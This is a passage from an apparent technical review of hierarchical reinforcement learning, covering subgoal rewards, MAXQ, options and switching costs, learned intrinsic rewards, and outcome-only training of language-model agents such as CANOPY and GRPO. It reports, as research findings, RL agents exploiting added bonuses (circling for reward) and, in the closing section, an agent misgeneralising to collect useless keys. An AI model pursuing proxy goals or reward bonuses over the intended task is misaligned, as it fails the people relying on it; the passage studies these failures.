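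Giving a subgoal its own policy and controlling when it stops limits how much a bad subgoal can reduce the task return. Suppose that in the earlier loop example a subordinate policy maximizes only the bonus for circling, but must stop after ten steps. If the top level runs it once and then heads for the goal, the task return falls from 0.904 to 0.818. When a single policy maximized the sum of the rewards, the same bonus reduced the task return to zero. The top level doesn't receive the bonus, so it can learn not to run the circling policy.

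Narrow subtasks can also make learning much faster. *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Chua, Lei and Lee, 2021) proves this for a task in which the agent goes left or right at each level of a branching tree. Most of the endpoints lead to a gate half the time, and one does so slightly more often. At the gate, one of two exits gives the reward. An agent that knows from earlier tasks how best to reach the gate only has to find the right exit. An agent without that knowledge also has to search the tree, and on at least one version of the task it loses on the order of 2^(W/2) times as much return while learning, where W is the depth of the tree. At a depth of 20, that is about a thousand times as much. The comparison leaves out the training on earlier tasks that the first agent needed to learn the subtasks.

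### How perfect subtasks can add up to a poor policy

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) presents MAXQ, a method in which a programmer divides a task into subtasks that call one another like routines in a program. In the paper's main example, a taxi on a five-by-five grid must fetch a passenger from one of four places and deliver them to one of the four. Each action earns a reward of −1, a delivery earns 20, and an illegal attempt to pick up or put down the passenger earns −10. The programmer splits the task into getting the passenger and delivering them, and both subtasks call another that drives the taxi to a given place.

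To define a subtask, the programmer specifies the states in which it ends, the actions and other subtasks it may use, and a pseudo-reward for each state in which it can end. This extra reward is usually zero for the endings the programmer wants and negative for the others. The subtask's policy also receives the main task's rewards until the subtask ends, so a taxi agent, for example, has a reason to hurry on every leg of the journey.

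Dietterich distinguishes two kinds of optimal policy. A policy is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the hierarchy earns more task return. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks it calls. MAXQ's learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy, which may earn less task return than a hierarchically optimal one.

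Suppose a robot must leave a room and reach a goal outside, with a reward of −1 for each step. The lower door is three steps away, and the goal is ten steps beyond it. The upper door is five steps away, and the goal is four steps beyond it. The programmer defines one subtask for leaving the room, with a pseudo-reward of zero at both doors, and another for walking from the door to the goal. The optimal policy for the first subtask takes the lower door because it is closer, and the optimal policy for the second then walks straight to the goal, for a total reward of −13. Leaving by the upper door would give −9. The hierarchy permits this route, but only if the policy for leaving the room is suboptimal for its own subtask.

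The programmer can fix this with a pseudo-reward of −6 at the lower door, which is the difference between the two remaining distances. Leaving by the lower door then earns a total of −9, and leaving by the upper door earns −5. With a pseudo-reward of −1, the robot would still choose the lower door. The programmer therefore has to know roughly what each ending is worth to the rest of the task, which is part of what the robot was supposed to learn. Dietterich acknowledges this burden and cites work by Dean and Lin in which the learning algorithm revises the programmer's guesses.

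A hierarchy can also exclude the best policy. If the programmer defines the subtask as leaving by the lower door, every policy that fits the hierarchy earns −13 or less, so the hierarchically optimal policy is no better than the recursively optimal one. Dietterich says earlier researchers had not noticed the difference between hierarchical and recursive optimality because each of their subtasks ended in a single state, in which case the difference doesn't arise.

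Despite this, there is a good reason to accept recursive optimality, because a subtask that doesn't depend on the rest of the task can ignore much of the world. The taxi has 500 states, but driving to a given place depends only on its position and the destination, which leaves 100 combinations. MAXQ learned much faster than an ordinary algorithm without a hierarchy when it used such simplifications, but without them it did no better than an existing hierarchical method, and sometimes worse.

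After training, the agent can recover some of the lost return by using its learned values to choose again at every step, instead of running each subtask to its end. But this requires it to learn values in every state, not only in those where a subtask may end.

### Lower levels that never receive the task reward

MAXQ's subtasks still receive the task's penalties while they run, but many later hierarchies remove even that link to the task reward. In a goal-conditioned hierarchy, the top level picks a subgoal, such as a position, every k steps and receives all the task reward earned during those steps. The lower level receives only an intrinsic reward for getting close to the subgoal. In *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020) set this reward to minus the distance to the subgoal after each step.

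One test task has a four-legged robot collect apples and avoid bombs. The lower level's reward does not penalize walking into a bomb that lies between the robot and its subgoal. Only the top level loses reward when this happens, so it has to learn to place subgoals with a safe path between them.

Close subgoals let the top level correct the path more often, so Zhang and colleagues restrict it to subgoals that the lower level can reach within k steps. They prove that in a deterministic task where every state can reach every other, this restriction doesn't reduce how well the hierarchy can perform, because for any distant subgoal there is a nearer one that makes an ideal lower level take the same k actions. The proof only compares hierarchies with and without the restriction, so it doesn't show that either matches the best policy for the task.

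The practical algorithm replaces the strict limit with a penalty on the top level, equal to a weight times the amount by which the subgoal's distance exceeds k, as a fraction of k. With k at 10, a subgoal 15 steps away incurs a penalty of half the weight. The penalty adds a reward term back into the top level's objective, but a fairly safe one. By the theorem, some best policy for the hierarchy never incurs it in a deterministic task, so no weight, however large, can make a worse policy score higher than that one. This requires accurate distances, which the algorithm has to estimate with a second network. In experiments on grids and simulated robots, the method improved on existing goal-conditioned hierarchies, including in environments with some randomness.

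With more randomness, a policy that reaches its goal every time can still lose half the available return. Chua and colleagues construct a room with two exits, both of which lead to rewards of about 1 per step for the rest of the episode. A reliable route to either exit takes H/2 steps, where H is the episode length. A shortcut takes only two steps but leads to a random exit, so a policy that must reliably reach a particular exit has to take the slow route.

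The best policy for the task takes the shortcut, since both exits are good, and earns nearly H. But if a hierarchy must pick one exit as its subgoal, its lower level avoids the shortcut, which would lead to the wrong exit about half the time. The lower level takes the reliable route and reaches its subgoal every time, but this leaves only H/2 steps to collect rewards. In a 100-step episode, the hierarchy earns about 50, while the best policy earns about 98. Reweighting the subgoal and task rewards is not an option because the lower level receives no task reward.

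A second construction produces a similar loss because the agent cannot switch to a different exit. The agent starts at the beginning of a long chain of states, and each attempt to leave the chain succeeds half the time. A failed attempt moves it to the next state, where it can try the exit there. An agent that can choose at every step leaves after about two attempts and again earns nearly H. An agent committed to the first state's exit must travel to the end of the chain and back to the start before it can try again, and earns about H/2.

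A designer who doesn't know how valuable each ending is can make a subgoal too loose or too strict. The robot's subgoal was too loose because it treated two doors as equally good when one was much better for the task. In Chua and colleagues' room, the subgoal is too strict because it treats two exits as different when either would do. Chua and colleagues avoid the loss by assuming that the time needed to reach a subgoal is predictable and close to the shortest possible. They prove that committing to one exit causes no loss when movement between exits is deterministic and the task suits the hierarchy.

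### Paying the bonus only when the option stops

In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) train options, which are sub-policies with their own stopping rules. An option collects the ordinary task reward while it runs. When it stops, it receives a stopping value, which is the agent's own estimate of the task return from that state onwards plus a bonus for the subgoal.

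They describe each state by a list of features xⱼ, such as being in a particular hallway, and estimate the state's value as the weighted sum of these features. For an option whose subgoal is feature i, the stopping value is

z(s) = v(s) + (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ) xᵢ(s)

where v(s) is the estimated value of the state, wᵢ is the feature's current weight in that estimate, and w̄ᵢ is an optimistic replacement for it. The option stops when z(s) is at least as large as the estimated value of continuing. The bonus is zero wherever the feature is absent, and the option can receive it only once per run, so it cannot collect the bonus by circling as the bicycle did.

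This stopping value would help in both rooms. In the robot's room, the estimates at the upper and lower doors would be −4 and −10, so adding the same bonus to both would still leave the upper door better. In the room with the shortcut, suppose an option has a bonus of b for the left exit. Ignoring discounting, the reliable route in a 100-step episode is worth 50 + b, and the shortcut is worth at least 98 + b/2, so the option takes the shortcut for any bonus below 96. Both calculations assume that the agent's value estimates are accurate.

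Sutton and colleagues' first example is a grid with two rooms joined by a hallway. Reaching the goal in the second room gives a reward of 1, and each step through a region between the start and the hallway gives a reward of -1. An option trained to take the shortest path to the hallway walks straight through this region, while a reward-respecting option goes around it. Adding a model of the reward-respecting option made planning considerably faster than planning with single actions alone, while adding a model of the shortest-path option made it slower.

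The size of the bonus still matters. Suppose a direct route to the hallway takes ten steps, two of which carry a penalty of 1 each, and a safe route takes 14. At a discount factor of 0.99, arriving four steps sooner increases the discounted bonus by about 3.6% of its size, so a bonus a little above 50 makes the direct route better. Sutton and colleagues saw the same pattern. With an optimistic weight of 1, the option avoided the penalised region. With a weight of 100 it took the shortest path, and with 10 its behaviour was in between.

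An oversized bonus does much less damage here than it would in a single policy's reward. The planner compares options by the task reward they earn and the value of the states where they stop, neither of which includes the bonus. It can also choose single actions instead of options. If an option ignores task penalties to reach its subgoal, the planner stops selecting it. In the two-room grid, the planner eventually found the best policy in every case. A goal-conditioned hierarchy often cannot bypass a flawed lower-level policy, because its top level can act only through the lower level.

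In a larger grid with four rooms and unreliable movement, planning was fastest with reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options. Planning with single actions started slowly but ended with a slightly higher estimated value than any method with options, though Sutton and colleagues think the difference may not be meaningful. These results are therefore evidence about planning speed in small grids, and don't show that options lead to better final policies.

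#### An option that never stops

If the task gives positive rewards all the time, an option that collects them may have no incentive to reach its subgoal. Lo, Roice and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models*, but add that a large enough reward at the subgoal can make it worthwhile to arrive soon.

Whether the objection applies to Sutton and colleagues' method depends on the value estimates. Suppose a task never ends and every step gives a reward of 0.02, so that with a discount factor of 0.99 every state is worth 2.0. An option ten steps from its subgoal gets a return of 2.0 by running forever. If it goes to the subgoal and stops, it gets 0.191 on the way and then 0.904 times the stopping value, after discounting. The stopping value is 2.0 plus the bonus, so the total is 2.0 plus 0.904 times the bonus, and any positive bonus makes stopping better.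 But early in training, the estimated value of every state may still be zero. The stopping value is then just the bonus, and running forever gives a higher return unless the bonus exceeds 2.0.

Lo and colleagues propose training the option on a mixture of the task reward and a cost of 1 per step:

m × task reward − (1 − m)

When m is 0, the option takes the shortest path to its subgoal. When m is 1, it optimizes only the task reward and may never stop. The suggested default is 0.5, though m can instead be raised until the option no longer reaches its subgoal reliably. At 0.5, a steady task reward has to exceed 1 per step before running forever is better than stopping.

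The penalty per step also makes the option less sensitive to the task reward. At 0.5, an ordinary step has a penalty of 0.5, and a step that loses a task reward of 1 has a penalty of 1.0. Ignoring discounting, the option would cross two squares that each lose a reward of 1 to avoid a detour of three extra steps, although speed may have almost no effect on the task reward. Lo and colleagues used the shortest-path version in their experiments. They passed the resulting subgoal values to the main agent as a potential, so a bad option could slow the agent down but could not change its best policy.

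### Why task return alone doesn't make options last

Designers could avoid all these difficulties by giving options no subgoals and training them on the task return alone. Option-critic (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2017) does this by adjusting the options' policies and termination rules to increase the task return. No added reward can then dominate, but the options tend to lose what made them useful.

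The termination rule depends on the option's advantage, which is the value of continuing with the current option minus the value of choosing again. Training makes the option more likely to stop when the advantage is negative and more likely to continue when it is positive. But if the agent chooses the best available option, continuing can never be worth more than choosing again, because the current option is among the choices. The advantage is then never positive, so training can only make options more likely to stop.

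In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) found that on Atari games the probability of stopping an option rose quickly to 100%, so each option lasted a single step. They point out that this is consistent with maximizing return, since single actions are enough to achieve the best possible return.

The options can also fail to become distinct. In Sutton and colleagues' four-room grid, option-critic learned to reach the goal but rarely produced four different and useful options. Some looked random in most of the grid because option-critic had learned mainly about the states along its usual path. Sutton and colleagues also attribute the result to the lack of separate stopping values, without which nothing gives the options different roles.

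#### A fixed cost for switching

Harb and colleagues' remedy is a deliberation cost, a penalty of η each time an option stops. They justify it by the computation needed to choose the next option. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, its average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this is about 0.11η for an option that continues 90% of the time, compared with η for one that always stops after one step.

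The termination update adds η to the advantage, so training makes an option more likely to stop only when choosing again would be better by more than η. Like the tolerance in a strict ordering of rewards, η is in units of task return, and it is roughly how much return the agent may give up to avoid a switch. The right value depends on the scale of the rewards, so an η of 0.02 has little effect in a game where state values are in the hundreds.

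The cost is also an added reward, with η as its weight, and Harb and colleagues tested two ways of using it. In one, it affects only the decision to stop. In the other, it also enters the values from which the agent learns to act. The scores for a cost of 0.02 were:

| Use of the switching cost | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| In the decision to stop only | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
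| In the values as well | 285 | 6,800 | 383 | 13,970 |

Across all the costs tested, the agent with a cost that affected only stopping beat the agent without one in 11 of 12 comparisons. When the cost also affected the values, it did so in 16 of 24. This fits the pattern that an added reward is safer when it influences fewer decisions. But the scores vary erratically from one cost to the next, with the score on Hero falling to zero at the smallest cost, and the paper doesn't report how much they would vary between repeated runs.

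On Amidar, where the player moves through a grid of corridors, the cost led the agent to keep to one option along a corridor and switch mostly at intersections, which is the kind of behaviour designers want from options.

#### A cost that depends on the alternatives

A fixed penalty is the same no matter how good the current option is. A later method made the penalty shrink as an option ran longer, but long-running options aren't necessarily good, and *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, November 2026) warns that such a rule could let one option take over.

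The paper's method learns a separate cost for each state and option. Ammoura and colleagues train this cost towards the amount by which the current option's value exceeds that of the best alternative, or towards zero if it doesn't. If the current option is worth 0.90 and the next best 0.85, the target is 0.05. If the goal then moves and the values change to 0.30 and 0.60, the target falls to zero and the agent is free to switch. They don't train the cost to maximize the return because that drives it to zero. A cost can only subtract from the return, so if everything else stays the same, the best cost is always zero.

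In a four-room grid, every method they tested reached the goal in every evaluation episode, so the results differ only in how directly the agents got there:

| Method | Steps to the goal | Average length of an option, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| No switching cost | 26.6 | 1.5 |
| Fixed cost of 0.01 | 30.2 | 2.3 |
| Cost that shrinks with duration | 68.7 | 27.3 |
| Cost based on the alternatives | 19.1 | 3.0 |

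The method with by far the longest options also took by far the longest routes. Making options last is therefore a poor goal in itself, even though researchers introduced these costs because options were too short.

The new cost helped most when the task changed. In Pinball, a simulation in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles, Ammoura and colleagues moved the goal after 250 episodes. Over the next ten episodes, their agent reached the new goal 52% of the time, compared with 18% for the fixed cost and 15% for the duration-based one. They ran each method only ten times, and the results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 27 to 38 percentage points. Over the 250 episodes after the change, the success rates were much closer, at 97%, 88% and 89%.

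The method also depends on the agent ranking its options correctly. If the agent overestimates its current option, the target is too high and discourages switching when switching would help. Ammoura and colleagues leave open whether the learned cost and the learned values always converge, since each depends on the other.

### The FourRooms study

In option-critic's best-known result, agents in a grid called FourRooms reach the goal faster when they have more options. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, September 2026) shows that learned termination does not contribute to this improvement, which many readers took as evidence that long-lasting behaviours help.

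Suppose the agent uses the same estimates to decide whether to stop an option and to choose the next one, and sets each state's value to that of its best option. The rule that maximizes return is to continue only if the current option has a higher value than the state. No option can have a higher value than the best one, so the agent stops at every step and behaves exactly as if it had no termination rule to learn.

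In practice, choosing an option and deciding when to stop it often rely on different estimates, because the agent sometimes chooses an option in order to explore. The learned termination rule can then prevent that exploration. Suppose the current option has reliably earned 0.5 and another has earned 0.4 on its only trial, although it would earn 0.9 on average. An agent that allows for uncertainty would choose the other option to learn more about it. But the termination rule compares the raw estimates of 0.5 and 0.4, so it never stops the current option to let the agent make that choice.

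Liu and Jing prove that this can lead to large losses. They construct a case with two options, each with two actions, in which the learned rule loses at least (T − 2)/64 in total over T steps. An agent that stops at every step loses at most 64 ln T plus about 2. After a million steps, the learned rule has lost at least 15,600, while the agent that always stops has lost fewer than 900. This is a worst case, and they also give an example in which the learned rule does better because it keeps the agent from exploring a bad option.

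Liu and Jing's experiments match this account. They compared learned termination with forced termination at every step in five versions of FourRooms, which differed in how randomly the agent moved. With two options, agents with learned termination needed 12 to 24% fewer steps to reach the goal. With four options, the difference was at most 5% in either direction. With eight, agents with learned termination needed 11 to 37% more steps. Liu and Jing attribute the reversal to how much exploration there is to block, which is little with two options and a lot with eight. In experiments with neural networks, neither method had a consistent advantage.

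They also tested a version in which each step gives a reward of -1, and calculated the exact average number of steps the trained agents would need, up to a limit of 1,000. The last column shows results for agents that sometimes took random actions during training while an option was running.

| Number of options | Learned termination | Forced termination | Forced termination, with exploration inside options |
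|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

Learned and forced termination give almost the same results at every number of options. Forced termination ends every option after one step, so the eightfold improvement in the middle columns cannot come from options that run for many steps.

#### Options that stop learning

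Liu and Jing trace the improvement to a fault in the options' policies. Option-critic's original settings multiply each advantage by 250 before it affects the choice of action. If an agent with four equally likely actions tries one and its advantage is 0.008, the probability of that action rises from 25% to more than 70%. An advantage of 0.032 raises it above 99.9%. The agent then almost never tries anything else in that state, and updates to the chosen action become tiny, so it keeps whichever action first looked good.

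They call this policy necrosis, and find it in about three fifths of the states for a typical option. Adding options makes it less likely that all of them have settled on a bad action in the same state, although it doesn't improve any individual option. That probability falls from 59% with one option to 4% with eight. If the options failed independently, all eight would fail together less than 2% of the time, so their failures are somewhat correlated.

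To test this explanation, Liu and Jing trained agents for 500 episodes with the original settings, then continued from the same point with and without random actions inside the options. In the version with a reward only at the goal, exploration cut the expected steps for agents with a single option from 306.7 to 55.4. All 350 training runs improved. With eight options, exploration raised the expected steps slightly, from 56.4 to 60.4. Once the agent explores properly, one option is enough and extra ones mostly make performance worse, as the last column of the table also shows.

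This is strong evidence about options trained on return alone, without subgoals, on one small benchmark with its original settings. It doesn't show that options are useless elsewhere. Harb and colleagues' Atari agents also had an entropy bonus that discouraged their options from settling on a single action, so necrosis is a less likely explanation for their results.

The short proof implies that Ammoura and colleagues' switching cost wouldn't change an agent's behaviour once its values are accurate. Their target is positive only where the current option is already the best one, and an agent that stopped there and chose the best option would choose the same one again. The shorter routes must therefore come from what happens while the values are still inaccurate, or from preventing occasional random switches. A fixed cost can change behaviour even when the values are accurate, but only by keeping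 the agent in an option that is worse for the task. A fixed cost is still worthwhile if switching uses scarce computation, which the task reward doesn't count.

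## Letting task results alone decide: learned rewards and outcome-only training

Option-critic trains its options on task return alone, so their shrinking to single steps is a failure only if long options are valuable in themselves. Designers can judge every addition the same way and keep it only if task results improve. EIPO and HEPO apply this test to the weight on a reward that a designer has already written. Some researchers learn the added reward itself from task results. Others add no reward and change the rest of the training until the task reward is enough.

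### The best reward for a limited agent

Designers usually train an agent on the same reward they judge it by. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat these as two separate functions. A fitness function F judges the agent and corresponds to the task return, while the agent learns from a reward function r. If h is the record of everything the agent does in its lifetime, including its early mistakes, the optimal reward function is

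r* = the r with the highest expected F(h)

averaged over the environments the agent might face. The task reward is itself one of the candidates, so the optimal reward cannot do worse on average. An addition that dominated the task would lose the comparison to the version without it.

In the first experiment, an agent lives in a six-by-six grid with two boxes. A closed box contains food, which escapes unless the agent eats it in the step after opening the box. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. In one version of the experiment, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best reward function gave 0.3 to 0.5 for having just eaten and −0.05 for most hungry steps, but only −0.01 for a hungry step in which a box had just opened. The agent therefore practised finding and opening boxes while they were empty, and was ready when the food appeared.

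Some of the other reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more often, but those agents didn't take the time to eat. This resembles the circling bicycle. The search rejects such rewards because it scores them only by how much the agents eat.

The second experiment has a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. The agent can sense the new worm only by standing on it.

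| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent moves at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus a bonus for actions not taken recently | 408.7 |

The agent plans with a learned model that treats the agent's current observation as a complete description of the world. The model therefore predicts food where the agent found it before, and an agent rewarded only for eating gets stuck. Adding a bonus for each action keeps the agent moving from corridor to corridor. The bonus is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that place.

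The best reward gave eating a weight of 0.147 and the bonus a weight of 0.989, so repeating an action after ten steps earned about six times as much as eating a worm. Over the agent's lifetime, worms contributed about 60 to the total reward, while the bonus contributed about 4,900 even if it averaged only half its maximum. Although nearly all the reward came from the bonus, the agent ate far more with the bonus than without it. The share of reward that an added term supplies is therefore a poor measure of whether it dominates the task objective.

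Singh and colleagues argue that a potential-based reward could not have helped in this way. Such a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and for an agent planning with this faulty model, the best policy under the eating reward is the one that gets it stuck.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010), the benefit of the bonus depended on how far ahead the agent could plan. Here the agent could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps, and reaching food sometimes required eight. An agent that planned no steps moved at random whatever its reward, and one that planned eight or more did as well as possible with the task reward alone. For agents in between, the bonus helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

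Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never need a reward different from the designer's. They optimized the reward separately at each planning depth. A reward that suits a weak agent may be useless or harmful once the agent improves, so a designer who learns a reward early in training has reason to keep updating it.

Learned rewards can carry over to other environments, though. In one of their maps, the agent cannot tell two squares of a dark room apart. With the task reward alone, it kept entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward included a penalty for places where the agent's predictions were poor, so the agent walked around the room and ate more than six times as much as it did with the task reward alone. The same reward also worked on a map where a fan blew the agent off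 course. There the agent ate 0.078 worms per step, compared with 0.081 under a reward optimized for that map. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, offers an evolutionary explanation, which is that a good reward function draws on what stays constant across environments and the agent learns the rest.

### Training the reward by gradient

Searching 54,000 reward functions by running a whole lifetime for each is feasible in a tiny grid but not for an agent that takes days to train. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, replaced this search with gradient steps for agents that plan by looking ahead. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the idea to agents that learn a policy.

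Their agent has a policy network with parameters θ and a reward network with parameters η, which gives an added reward for each action in each state. Training alternates between two updates, with step sizes α and β:

- θ′ = θ + α ∇_θ [J_task + λ J_added]
- η′ = η + β ∇_η J_task(θ′)

The first update trains the policy on the sum of the task reward and the added reward, as usual. The second adjusts the added reward's parameters, η, only to increase task return. Task return depends on η through the updated policy parameters, θ′, so the chain rule gives the gradient as ∇_θ′ J_task multiplied by ∇_η θ′. The method raises the added reward for an action if a higher reward would have moved the policy in a direction that increases task return, and lowers it if that move would have decreased task return.

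If the agent in the loop example sometimes reaches the goal, moving its policy towards circling lowers the task return, so the second update reduces the reward for circling. But if the agent has never reached the goal, every episode has a task return of zero and the reward network learns nothing, so this method cannot replace a novelty bonus at that stage. It also adjusts the reward based only on the effect of one policy update. Searching over whole lifetimes found a reward for practising with empty boxes, which would be hard to find with this method because the benefit came thousands of steps later.

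Zheng and colleagues tested the method on small networks with the standard algorithms of 2018, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. The agent with a learned reward outscored the same agent without one on all 15 Atari games, by more than 10% on nine of them. However, the comparison favours the learned reward, because the researchers tried up to 24 combinations of settings for it and reported the best, while the agent without it used default settings.

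They did no such tuning for each task on five simulated robots that received their accumulated task reward only every 20 steps. The learned reward helped four of the robots but hurt the fifth, a four-legged one called Ant, so Ant fits the definition of dominance. Training the added reward on task return evidently doesn't guarantee that it helps, perhaps because the method has to estimate both gradients from noisy experience.

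In another test, the policy received the learned reward but not the task reward. It did about as well as with both rewards on three robots, better on one and worse on one. The reward network had learned enough about the task for its reward to replace the task reward it was meant to supplement.

EIPO (2022) uses task return to adjust one multiplier instead of a whole network. Fewer things can go wrong, but it can't learn a useful bonus that the designer didn't think of.

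### CANOPY and the case for adding nothing

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore More, Drift Less* that a single outcome reward is sufficient to train small language models on long tasks, but that the usual training procedure wastes it. Their method, CANOPY, published in September 2026, therefore changes the procedure but not the reward. Many researchers believe that the outcome reward is too sparse for such training, so they add process rewards, demonstrations or other support.

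They tested it mainly on AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday applications and about 100 users. An agent writes and runs Python code over dozens of turns, and tests then check the final state of the applications. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Only 90 tasks are available for training.

The first problem they identify is that GRPO learns nothing from the outcome reward when all the attempts at a task have the same result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of n attempts contains both successes and failures is

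1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model solves a task 5% of the time, the chance that a group of attempts is mixed, with both successes and failures, is 34% for 8 attempts and 81% for 32. Small groups also give erratic updates. If one attempt out of 8 succeeds, its advantage is 2.6 and each failure's is −0.38, so the update depends mostly on one lucky attempt. At the same 5% success rate, 83% of mixed groups of 8 have only one success, compared with 40% of mixed groups of 32.

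Larger groups are also less likely to contain only failed attempts, a case in which an added reward dominates. At the same success rate, every attempt fails in 66% of groups of 8 and 19% of groups of 32.

The second problem is drift. Training repeats the same 90 tasks many times, and the model's attempts become more and more alike. CANOPY counters this by adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model and by updating the model only once on each batch of attempts. It also counts every token equally, because averaging within each attempt first would give less weight to tokens in long attempts, which often contain recoveries from errors.

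Before training with CANOPY, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model completed 32.4% of AppWorld's normal test tasks and 19.7% of its challenge tasks, some of which involve applications absent from training. After training, it averaged 83.2% and 66.1% over four attempts, with higher limits on turns and text than in training. A single submission scored 86.9% and 67.6% and topped the public leaderboard in February 2026. The next-best trained model scored 75.2% and 58.5%, although systems built around larger commercial models have reportedly scored higher on the normal tasks.

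Pu and colleagues then retrained the model with one change at a time and tested it on the normal tasks, using the original limits:

| Change to the training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 79.5% |
| Partial credit for the share of tests passed | 77.7% |
| Averaging within each attempt first | 74.1% |
| Hardest tasks left out | 73.5% |
| No penalty for moving away from the original model | 72.5% |
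| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | 63.1% |
| Two updates per batch instead of one | 62.1% |

Partial credit didn't help with 32 attempts per task. The 1.8-point difference is too small to show harm, since each row comes from a single training run. Pu and colleagues didn't test partial credit with 8 attempts, where it should help most. The 8-attempt run also used a quarter as many attempts in total, so its lower score may reflect less training rather than smaller groups. They call this the most important open check on their argument.

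CANOPY adds no reward on AppWorld, but it has a second objective, a penalty with a weight of 0.0001 for moving away from the original model. Removing the penalty lowered task results by seven points, so in this case the designer's addition helped.

The same approach worked on software repair. Training raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that a nine-billion-parameter model solved from 31.3% to 47.9%, or 50.2% with a larger budget at test time. None of the 5,639 training tasks came from the code repositories in the test. Pu and colleagues departed slightly from a pure outcome reward by giving −0.2 to attempts that crashed, ran out of time or produced no usable patch. When every attempt at a task fails, this penalty favours submitting any patch that can be tested. That is probably harmless, because a wrong patch still earns nothing.

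None of this shows that outcome-only training is the best option. SWE-MILE's milestone credit improved another model's results on the same benchmark, and that model was the same size. CANOPY also requires a lot of compute. Its AppWorld run needed 259,200 attempts and about 2,690 GPU-hours to learn from 90 tasks.

It also needs reliable outcomes. If a server crash counts as a failure, training discourages whatever the agent was doing at the time. Before Pu and colleagues repaired faults in their AppWorld server, similar runs stalled at about 47%, and comparable training afterwards reached 73 to 74%. CANOPY has no reward to use for tasks such as open-ended research, where no program can check the result.

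### The step credit already in GRPO

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that GRPO gives different credit to different steps when several responses in a group begin with the same text, even though an outcome reward gives every token in a response the same advantage.

Suppose six responses have rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth share an opening. The model produces the same words in the same context in all three, so their three advantages act on the same probabilities and add up. This has the same effect as rewarding the opening with the average outcome of the responses that contain it. That average is 0.33, below the group's mean of 0.42, so the opening gets an advantage of −0.22 in each response. After the responses diverge, each continuation gets its own outcome as its reward.

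The proof assumes that every token counts equally and that training makes one update per batch, as in CANOPY. Sullivan and Koller checked how often responses overlap while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. With six responses per group, 99.8% of 6,700 groups contained a shared opening, and with 36 responses per group, all 1,100 groups did. These counts include openings of a single token, but the shared part grew during training.

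They take this as a reason to doubt that GRPO needs separate process rewards. The implicit credit has an advantage over a designer's milestones because it averages task rewards and so introduces no second goal. But it distinguishes between steps only where responses overlap. If two attempts to repair a program diverge at the third action, all the remaining actions within each attempt get the same credit, including the useful work in a failed attempt. SWE-MILE's milestones address this problem.

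The implicit credit can also be misleading. In the example, training makes the shared opening less likely even though the best response starts with it. The effect is three times as large because three responses contain the opening. The low average accurately describes how the model currently does from that opening, but the model may stop using the opening before it has learned to finish the good response reliably.

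Sullivan and Koller's remedy, λ-GRPO, divides the effect on each token by the number of responses that share it. Here λ stands for a set of responses, not the weight on an added reward. In a toy task, a small model chose left or right four times. The reward was 1 for one path, −1 for the other paths with the same first turn, and 0.7 for the rest. By the end of training, the model never chose the best path under ordinary GRPO but chose it 75% of the time under λ-GRPO.

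On five mathematics benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% after ordinary GRPO and 55.8% after λ-GRPO. The original model had averaged 51.8%, so part of λ-GRPO's advantage came from avoiding this drop. With a penalty for moving away from the original model, the averages were 53.9% for GRPO and 57.4% for λ-GRPO. A smaller Llama model improved in one setting and got very slightly worse in the other.

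### Keys, chests and subgoals nobody rewarded

The main objection to relying on task results is that an agent can come to pursue even an unrewarded subgoal for its own sake. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that remain competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal.

In one experiment, Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest required a key, and the agent was rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which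 showed what it was carrying.

The agent behaves as one would expect if it had an excessive bonus for keys, but this isn't dominance, because there was no added reward to remove. Barto's account of reinforcement learning suggests how the behaviour could arise. Many algorithms learn to predict future reward, and a rise in the prediction reinforces the action that caused it. Picking up a key in training reliably led to a chest, so the agent could learn to value keys without being rewarded for them.

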